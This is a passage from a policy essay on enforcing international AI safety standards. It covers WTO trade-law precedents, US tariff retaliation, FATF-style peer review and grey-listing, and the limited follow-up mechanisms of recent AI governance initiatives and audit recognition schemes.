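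The WTO's Appellate Body, its highest tribunal, was more permissive in *US–Shrimp* in 1998. The United States had banned shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles, which closely resembles the plan for AI. The tribunal accepted that a government could, in principle, make imports depend on the exporting country's policies. But it objected to how the United States had applied the ban:

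- It required other countries to adopt essentially the American programme, even if another one might work as well.
- It negotiated seriously with some countries and not with others.
- It gave countries no formal hearing and no written reasons when it refused to certify them.
- It rejected shrimp caught with turtle-safe equipment if the country had no certificate.

The United States then agreed to accept programmes comparable in effectiveness and tried to negotiate a treaty with the countries that had complained. In 2001, the Appellate Body upheld the revised scheme.

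An AI coalition could meet most of these conditions by accepting different testing systems that worked equally well, offering talks to every host country and explaining its refusals. The objection about turtle-safe shrimp is harder to meet. It suggests that a careful developer in an uncertified country needs some way to qualify on its own, but Trager and colleagues propose certifying countries so that members don't have to examine companies. Members would have to send auditors to the developer to make this exception.

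In a later tuna case, Mexico challenged the American conditions for a "dolphin-safe" label. The Appellate Body ruled in 2012 that the difference in risk did not justify the stricter conditions the United States applied in the waters where Mexico's fleet fished. The United States tightened its rules elsewhere and eventually won, about ten years after Mexico filed its complaint. The EU could lose a similar case if it required signed logs from American developers but accepted Mistral's account of its tests without logs.

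The label fell under the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, which permits mandatory product rules for aims such as safety. The agreement gives weight to international standards, so standards from an International AI Organization would help. But its definition of such rules covers product characteristics "or their related processes and production methods", and it's unclear whether a test that leaves no trace is "related" to the model. Labels avoid this problem because the definition deals with them separately. A rule requiring a "not independently tested" label might therefore be easier to defend legally than a ban, though it would do less to stop a dangerous model.

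### Online services, exceptions and appeals

The agreement on technical barriers doesn't apply to services, and most customers use frontier models online. Under the General Agreement on Trade in Services, members have a general duty to treat different countries equally. Most of their other duties depend on what each member promised for each type of service, often in the 1990s. The EU and the United States made broad promises on computer services. No WTO tribunal has decided whether a general-purpose model is a computer service, or whether it becomes a legal or medical service when it does a lawyer's or doctor's work.

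In *US–Gambling* (2005), the WTO's Appellate Body treated a complete ban on foreign online betting as a quota of zero, which breached a US commitment to open its market in services. A coalition accused of imposing such a quota on AI models would reply that it was setting a quality standard, because any tested model could enter. That distinction is plausible, but no tribunal has ruled on it for AI. Model weights inside an imported robot are probably part of a good, while a download could count as either a good or a service.

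A tariff would raise different legal questions. In 1998, WTO members agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions such as software downloads. Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026) reports that this agreement lapsed on 30 March 2026, and that by May, 60 of the 166 members had agreed to keep not charging each other these duties. The EU and the United States both wanted to make the original agreement permanent, so neither is likely to be the first to impose a tariff on AI services.

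If an exclusion breaks one of these promises, the coalition can still rely on an exception. The treaties on goods and services both allow measures that are necessary to protect human life or health, unless they discriminate unjustifiably or disguise a restriction on trade. Tribunals weigh the importance of the aim, how much the measure contributes to that aim, how much the measure restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available.

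Preventing attacks on hospitals and power grids is clearly important, so the dispute would probably be about alternatives to the trade measure. The developer's government could say that the coalition should have fined the developer or run its own test of the model. The coalition could answer that such a test wouldn't show what had happened inside the company. That answer would be more convincing if the developer had already refused an inspection and ignored a fine.

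Governments can also invoke the WTO exception for essential security interests. In 2019, a WTO panel rejected the view that each government alone decides when the exception applies, and examined whether there was a real emergency in international relations. An AI agent's attack on a country's power grid might qualify, but a missed test at an ally's company would hardly do so.

Even a clear panel ruling may never take effect, because the losing government can leave the case unresolved by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear appeals since 2019. Mail & Guardian counts 25 such appeals. The Appellate Body is empty because the United States blocks the appointment of new members. According to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), the United States opposed a proposal to fill the vacancies for the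 102nd time on 24 November, although 132 WTO members supported it.

Some WTO members have agreed to use arbitration for appeals instead. They include the EU, China and Brazil, according to The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026), but not the United States. China could therefore obtain a final ruling against a European AI measure, while an American case might never reach one. The United States would probably not wait for a ruling anyway, since it can impose tariffs under its own law.

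### What governments have tried

There is no well-known case of a government using a trade measure to enforce a rule about how developers build or test AI. The EU can order a model off its market under the AI Act, but it has not publicly done so.

An American rule on chip exports came fairly close to a trade measure that enforces process standards for AI developers. The rule, issued by the Biden administration in January 2025, would have let approved data-centre operators abroad import large numbers of advanced chips if they met security and reporting requirements. It covered how operators protected chips and models, not whether developers tested the models. The Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule, days before companies had to comply.

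Outside AI, the United States has recently penalised countries for weak rules. It investigated how its trading partners ban imports made with forced labour and enforce those bans, then imposed tariffs of 10% or 12.5%, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *USTR Proposes Additional Section 301 Tariffs On 13 Countries* (2026). As in the AI proposal, the penalty for a government's failings falls on exporters even if their own supply chains are clean.

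The US forced-labour tariffs are a poor model for a coalition that wants others to trust its motives. National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026) explains that these tariffs, together with newly proposed ones on industrial overcapacity, effectively replace tariffs that the Supreme Court struck down in February 2026, so forced labour may not have been the main reason for them. Brazil has challenged the 12.5% tariff on its goods and a separate 25% tariff at the WTO, and the United States blocked its first request for a panel.

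### Retaliation

A European exclusion of an American model would probably provoke American tariffs. In July 2026, the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms. On 24 July, President Trump responded by announcing an investigation under Section 301, which lets the president impose tariffs on countries whose practices the government finds unfair (Ingham, *Trump orders 301 investigation into EU over Google's €890m fine*, 2026; CBS News, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*, 2026). The investigation had apparently not formally begun by 28 November, when the Townhall opinion column *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (2026) was still urging him to open it. As the column points out, he doesn't need the new Democratic Congress to agree.

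Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs* reports that Trump also threatened a 100% tariff on goods from EU countries that planned new taxes on digital services. In late November, the State Department repeated its opposition to an EU-wide tax of this kind, according to TechCentral.ie's *White House opposes proposed European tax on Big Tech*.

These amounts can be far larger than anything at stake in one AI case. National Law Review reports that on 25 November the United States proposed a 15% tariff on EU goods over industrial overcapacity, or 20% if it finds consultations or existing commitments unsatisfactory. The EU sells the United States roughly €500 billion of goods a year. If trade stayed the same and no goods were exempt, the extra five percentage points would add about €25 billion a year in duties. That is more than 20 times the maximum fine in the earlier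 example, although American importers would pay the duties and bear some of the cost.

The threats seem to have had some effect. Mediafax's *UE vrea să restricționeze accesul copiilor la rețelele sociale*, citing the Financial Times, reports that they have influenced how the Commission has handled cases against American companies over the past 18 months. One official said Brussels avoids needless provocation on technology. Anthony Whelan, the Commission's most senior competition official, denied that political pressure stops it from opening investigations. Both statements could be true, because the Commission could open a case and then pursue it gently.

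Countries could reduce this risk by acting together, so that Washington couldn't single one out. They could also act first in a case where the developer's refusal is hard to defend, such as denying access after its agent had damaged a hospital. A 2023 EU law allows the bloc to answer economic pressure with its own restrictions, including on services. A small country acting alone would not have these protections.

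### Protectionism, dependence and consent

Foreign governments will suspect that an AI safety measure is meant to help local companies. The suspicion is reasonable in Europe, where Mistral would gain customers if its American competitors had to leave. A partisan column in Townhall quotes France's Europe minister, Benjamin Haddad, describing money from a Google fine as "a new revenue stream". A remark like this would be awkward in a trade dispute. The best answer is to apply the rule to local developers first and publish how often inspectors visit each company. If Mistral's records are no better than OpenAI's, it should lose market access on the same terms.

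A more serious problem is that members depend on the models they would exclude, as was the case with the FDA's bans on scarce drugs. Members could exclude only a developer's newest model and let customers keep using the previous one. Most customers could probably tolerate this for six months, but security teams might not if attackers were using newer models against them.

The milder measure also deters much less. If the newest model brings in a tenth of revenue, excluding it from the EU for six months costs the developer in the example only $0.4 billion. The probability of detection would then have to reach 77% for the penalty to outweigh the smallest gain in the table. Members therefore need a credible threat of wider exclusion, which means having a second supplier ready before any dispute starts.

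The hardest objection to answer is that the United States hosts most frontier developers and would have to join. Without it, members of the certification scheme would have to refuse most of the best models or ignore their own rule. Trager and colleagues suggest starting with a smaller group of countries and adding others later. A group that buys AI but hosts little of it could impose economic costs, but American officials would still control any compulsory access to the evidence.

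However, American developers, unlike the Chinese audit firms, may be able to cooperate without their government's permission. A coalition could offer market access to any developer that admitted the coalition's inspectors. Unlike the certification plan, this would require developers to trust foreign officials with their secrets, and the US government could still object.

Trager and colleagues suggest persuading host governments to join by reserving seats on the new organisation's board for the countries with the most advanced AI industries. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a similar arrangement for nuclear technology. But those countries would help write the standards the organisation uses to judge their own regulators, and would have an interest in keeping those standards low.

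## Coordinating enforcement among governments

Governments can also cooperate on enforcement without threatening anyone's trade. They can share the reports that developers file, accept one another's audits, or review how well one another's regulators work. This cooperation is most useful in countries that use frontier models but host no developer.

Sharing incident reports is the easiest form of coordination to start. In the Medicare case, an American or European regulator that had received a report in August could have warned Australia weeks before OpenAI did, provided the law allowed it. The EU's AI Act lets authorities exchange confidential information with a foreign regulator only if the two sides have a confidentiality arrangement. Governments would also need a common definition of an incident, because California's law covers far fewer events than the EU code.

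Sharing reports also helps regulators verify what developers tell them. If a developer tells EU regulators that an agent reached five outside systems but tells Japanese regulators that it reached three, neither would notice the discrepancy without seeing the other's report.

Few governments seem ready to coordinate enforcement. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. It used only public information, so it would have missed private channels between security agencies. G7 finance ministers plan to rehearse their response to AI risks together, but as of mid-October they had not announced a date, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026).

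Accepting a foreign audit requires more trust, because the government relies on work it did not supervise. Peer review can provide some of that trust. Officials from several countries examine how one member country supervises its companies and publish what they find. They need access to the regulator's files and must be willing to criticise an ally in public.

### How financial regulators review one another

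Canada wants to model an AI body on the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 group of large economies created in 2009 after the banking crisis. The FSB's members include finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 24 countries and territories and the EU, and they agree to let other members review them. In a country review, the national authorities answer a questionnaire and discuss their answers with a team of officials from other members, which drafts a report. A committee of members then debates the draft, and the FSB publishes the final version with recommendations.

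The Financial Stability Board's charter creates no legal obligations, and the board cannot fine a member or inspect a bank. A country that ignores a recommendation mainly risks embarrassment.

The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to combat money laundering. *Do Warnings Change Behavior* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) describes how the FATF reviews countries. At least six months before a visit, its secretariat sets a timetable with the country. A team of about five experts in law, finance and policing studies the country's laws and data, then spends roughly ten business days there. At least 27 weeks later, the FATF's members discuss the draft report and have the final say on its wording.

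The report gives the country one set of grades for whether its laws match the FATF's 40 recommendations and another for how effectively its system achieves 11 outcomes in practice (Kida and Paetzold, 2021, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*).

The FATF gives countries three years to correct deficiencies and plans to review each country every six years. According to AML Intelligence, countries with the worst results have only a one-year observation period before the FATF can put them on its public "grey list". One of four regional groups drafts an action plan in consultation with the country and meets its officials three times a year, as FIA's *How the FATF lists and de-lists countries* (2025) explains. The FATF also keeps a blacklist of countries that make too little progress or refuse to cooperate. In October 2026 it contained Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, according to National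 Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026).

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) put Côte d'Ivoire on its grey list in October 2024, and the country agreed to a plan to improve its financial supervision, investigations and enforcement. In June 2026 the FATF concluded that the country had substantially completed the plan. It then sent a team to check that the reforms were working and removed the country from the list on 30 October, according to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026).

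A first listing takes about two years under this procedure. Preparation, the visit and the wait for the members' meeting take at least 55 weeks, and the observation period accounts for the rest. A similar scheme for AI could assess regulators, as the aviation scheme does, but would be too slow to keep up with new models.

### What grey-listing changes

The grey list itself imposes no penalty. National Law Review points out that banks do not have to apply extra checks to every customer connected to a listed country. But many banks feed the FATF's lists into automated compliance systems, and some would rather drop a customer than pay for more checks.

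Kida and Paetzold estimated the effect using data on 89 mostly emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. Capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of quarterly GDP around a listing, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4.6% to 10.5%. Most earlier studies had found a much smaller effect, and some had found almost none. The estimate falls to 4.8% if the window covers one quarter on each side of the announcement instead of three.

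Lagarda and Verastegui studied 86 countries and found a smaller fall in flows, of 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. This included a sudden drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points at the time of listing, which is hard to attribute to bad news that markets already knew. For a country with a quarterly GDP of $25 billion, the loss would be $325 million to $650 million a quarter under the newer estimates and $1.9 billion under Kida and Paetzold's. Flows recovered only 40% to 70% of the loss after a country left the list.

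None of this shows that listing reduces money laundering, and Lagarda and Verastegui don't claim that it does. Some of the missing money may have moved into channels their data did not cover, such as cryptocurrencies.

Countries can also pass laws mainly to get off the list. In the early 2000s, the FATF mostly checked whether the right laws existed. In 2012–13, it shifted its attention to whether they worked. Kida and Paetzold note that countries removed for legal reforms may have returned to the list because they had not put those reforms into practice. Panama left the list in 2016 and returned in 2019, and Pakistan left in 2015 and returned in 2018. A 2025 paper by Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues, cited by Lagarda and Verastegui, argues that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance.

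Poor countries may enforce standards weakly because they lack investigators, not because they are evading their commitments. The FATF's president said that 84% of the outcomes the organization had assessed in the least developed countries showed low effectiveness, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*.

A government could similarly copy the cyber-test rule into law but never ask a developer for a log. Reviewers of AI regulators should therefore grade a law and its enforcement separately, as the FATF now does.

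Listing also has less effect on rich countries. Lagarda and Verastegui found that the fall in inflows was concentrated in emerging and developing economies. In 2016, FATF reviewers gave the United States their lowest grade for its rules on identifying who owns companies, but the FATF did not grey-list it. The criticism probably helped persuade Congress to pass a law requiring most companies to report their owners. In March 2025, however, the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the United States, which removed most of the law's coverage. The FATF adopted a new evaluation of the country in October 2026 and planned to publish it in December.

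### What the AI proposals promise

The AI proposals and agreements have much weaker follow-up than the FATF has. The table separates what the parties promised from how anyone would check and enforce those promises.

| Initiative | Promise | Who would check | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology stability board | None yet, though Canada wants testing before release | The board, if governments create it | Undecided |
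| UN statement | To explore creating an institution that sets standards and enables verification | That institution, if governments create it | Nothing |
| Paris Call | Some independent testing, early warnings, and ways to shut models down | Outside testers could check some models, but nobody has the job of checking every promise | No announced sanction |
| Hiroshima reporting framework | Answers to a common questionnaire | Nobody evaluates the answers | No penalty |
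| US–China dialogue | Talks and a channel for AI incidents | The two governments | Either side can stop talking |

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, proposed the stability board in September 2026. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, said it would test models before release to see whether they were "aligned" with their intended purpose (Narcity, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*). In November, Carney called the lack of global AI governance an "enormous risk", for reasons including biological threats and harm to democracy (Euronews, *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an 'enormous risk'*, 2026). But on 3 December, Solomon would not confirm that the board would be set up (Global News, 2026).

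The plan combines testing models with reviewing regulators, which are quite different jobs. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) reviews regulators and does not test banks. A board that tested AI models would need specialist staff, secure computers and access to unreleased models, while one that reviewed regulators would need only regulators willing to answer questions. Governments could start a reviewing board much sooner, though many have no AI regulator to review.

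Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board and governor of the Bank of England, seems to want both regulation and testing. In August he asked several G20 countries to control the development and release of frontier models, according to Realitatea Financiară's *Şeful Băncii Angliei avertizează G20*. Mediafax's *Șeful Băncii Angliei, avertisment cu privire la Inteligența Artificială* reports that he later called for more international testing and access to the latest American models.

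Twenty countries, including Canada, Germany, South Africa and Turkey, issued the UN statement of 22 September. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) quotes the statement's proposal for an institution able to "enable verification" and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. The signatories asked UN members only to "explore" the idea, so a country could fulfil its promise by holding a single meeting.

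Reports differ on who signed the Paris Call on 9 November. BetaKit counts six countries and ten companies. Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026) gives the same numbers, citing the Canadian prime minister's office. The countries are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and the companies include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere and Hugging Face. Global News adds Japan, while Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) counts seven participating companies. The Canadian list is the most detailed and probably the most reliable. Japan's prime minister made a statement after the meeting, which may explain why some reporters included it. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

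The signatories also promised to work on a public repository of non-sensitive risk assessments in a standard format. The repository could help a regulator notice that one developer had tested its model for far less time than the others. According to Libnanews, the French presidency's announcement included no timetable or sanctions.

Under the Hiroshima framework, the G7 agreed a code of conduct with 11 actions in 2023 and later added a questionnaire that companies could answer voluntarily. *How Canada Can Advance International AI Governance at the G7* (da Mota, Hall and Osborne, 2025) pointed out that a company could submit false answers or describe poor practices and still receive recognition under the framework's brand. The paper suggested that governments make reports compulsory, perhaps as a condition of public contracts, and that a council review the answers. A contract condition is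 attractive because a government could cancel the contract over a false answer.

The United States and China announced an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents in September 2026. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* gives the American name for the talks, while China's statement called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November. The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding if an agent from one country attacked systems in the other, but neither government would learn from it whether the developer had tested the agent first.

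### The American objection

On the day of the UN statement, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States opposed any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. He has also dismissed the calls for regulation as the product of a conspiracy.

Vice-President J. D. Vance had given more specific reasons in February 2025, when the United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit declaration, which 61 countries, including China, supported. Aktuálně.cz's *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci* reports that he warned against regulation that would stop developers from taking risks, and against ideological interference with free speech. He also wanted the United States to keep its lead in AI.

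Countries without frontier developers would lose little if an international body delayed a model, while the United States could lose revenue and part of its lead. Using inspectors from many countries would also give spies more opportunities. These are good reasons to limit what an international body can see and do, but weaker reasons to refuse peer review, which would let American officials keep developers' secrets in the United States.

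The administration accepts some checks. It set up a voluntary scheme for federal agencies to evaluate frontier models before release, although the agencies cannot block a release. Realitatea Financiară also reports that the administration restricted Anthropic's frontier models in early 2026 because of cyber risks, then lifted the restrictions in July after the company agreed to more safeguards.

European leaders hope the Democrats' victory in Congress will help. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen wants to discuss global governance with Congress but expects progress to take time, according to the Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. Britain has also moved closer to the European position. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants AI at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027.

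### Accepting another country's audit

Mutual recognition would let a developer use one audit in several countries. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank et al., 2025) found that companies don't know which rules to follow or whom to hire to check their compliance. Recognition could reduce this problem, but experience with medicines suggests it takes a long time to arrange. The EU and the United States signed an agreement in 1998 that was meant to cover drug-factory inspections. The Food and Drug Administration later assessed the EU's national inspectorates one at a time and did not recognise all of them for human medicines until July 2019.

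The main danger is that one weak member weakens enforcement everywhere. Suppose five countries accept one another's audits of the cyber-test rule, and auditors would catch 40% of breaches in four of them but only 10% in the fifth. In the earlier example, a breach is unprofitable once the chance of detection exceeds 26%. A developer that had skipped its tests would therefore hire an auditor in the fifth country, and the breach would become profitable in all five. Faveri and colleagues list preventing this kind of shopping around as one purpose of aligning rules.

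Members would need the same rules for auditors, especially on who chooses and pays them. A country that assigns auditors at random would gain little if it had to accept reports from auditors that developers in California had chosen.

Governments would also need shared test methods, because two honest auditors can get different scores for the same model if they give it different tools or numbers of attempts. The existing body closest to providing them is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Members have tested models together, and a 2025 exercise on AI agents, which included cyber tasks, was mainly meant to improve testing methods. But the network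 does not accredit auditors or certify developers, and it cannot compel a company to do anything.

Exchanging confidential findings is harder because test transcripts can help attackers. The auditor could send foreign officials the test dates, a list of gaps in the evidence, and a hash of the model's weights to identify the tested version. If the officials had a specific doubt, they could read the transcripts in a secure room in the host country.

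Finally, members need a way to quickly suspend recognition of one another's audit reports. Aviation authorities normally rely heavily on the country that certifies an aircraft. But after the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, China, the EU and others grounded the aircraft before the United States did, and European officials reviewed the changes themselves before allowing it to fly again. An AI agreement should let a member stop accepting reports from one auditor, or from a whole country, without first proving fraud. A refusal to show the file behind a report should be sufficient grounds. The agreement should also specify what happens to models already on sale when recognition is suspended, so that dependence on them doesn't deter regulators from acting.

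### Whether promises without sanctions bind anyone

In 1993 the legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that governments usually intend to keep their agreements, and break them mostly because the wording is unclear, they lack the means to comply, or change takes time. On this view, regular reports, reviews and technical help work better than punishment. Repeated review can also help officials who already want reform, because they can show their ministers a critical report and the date of the next one.

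George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that governments often comply with agreements because the agreements require little beyond what they would have done anyway. High compliance is therefore poor evidence that an agreement changed anything. More demanding agreements give governments more reason to cheat, so they need stronger enforcement.

Bank regulation offers some support for the second view. In 2014 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, graded the EU's rules "materially non-compliant". Its reviewers criticised an exemption for certain derivatives, but the EU kept it. A large economy can keep its rules despite a bad grade if banks and investors don't act on the grade.

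The Paris Call also looks more like a record of existing practice than a new constraint. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral had already signed the EU code, which requires incident reports and, in many cases, outside testing. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that the call would never work without "teeth" and people to follow up.

The public repository is the best test of this criticism. The agreement will have changed companies' behaviour if the repository leads them to publish comparable test dates, methods and results that they previously kept private, rather than merely collecting documents from their websites.

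The FATF's experience suggests that an agreement without sanctions can still influence governments if outsiders act on its findings. For AI, a poor review of a country's regulator could lead the EU's AI Office to demand more records from developers based there, and banks or insurers to ask for their own audits of those developers. The stability board would therefore be worth creating even without the power to punish. It should publish grades on a fixed schedule and later check whether each regulator has corrected its faults. If the United States stayed out, reviewers could still assess American law from public documents, but they could not see how officials handled individual cases.
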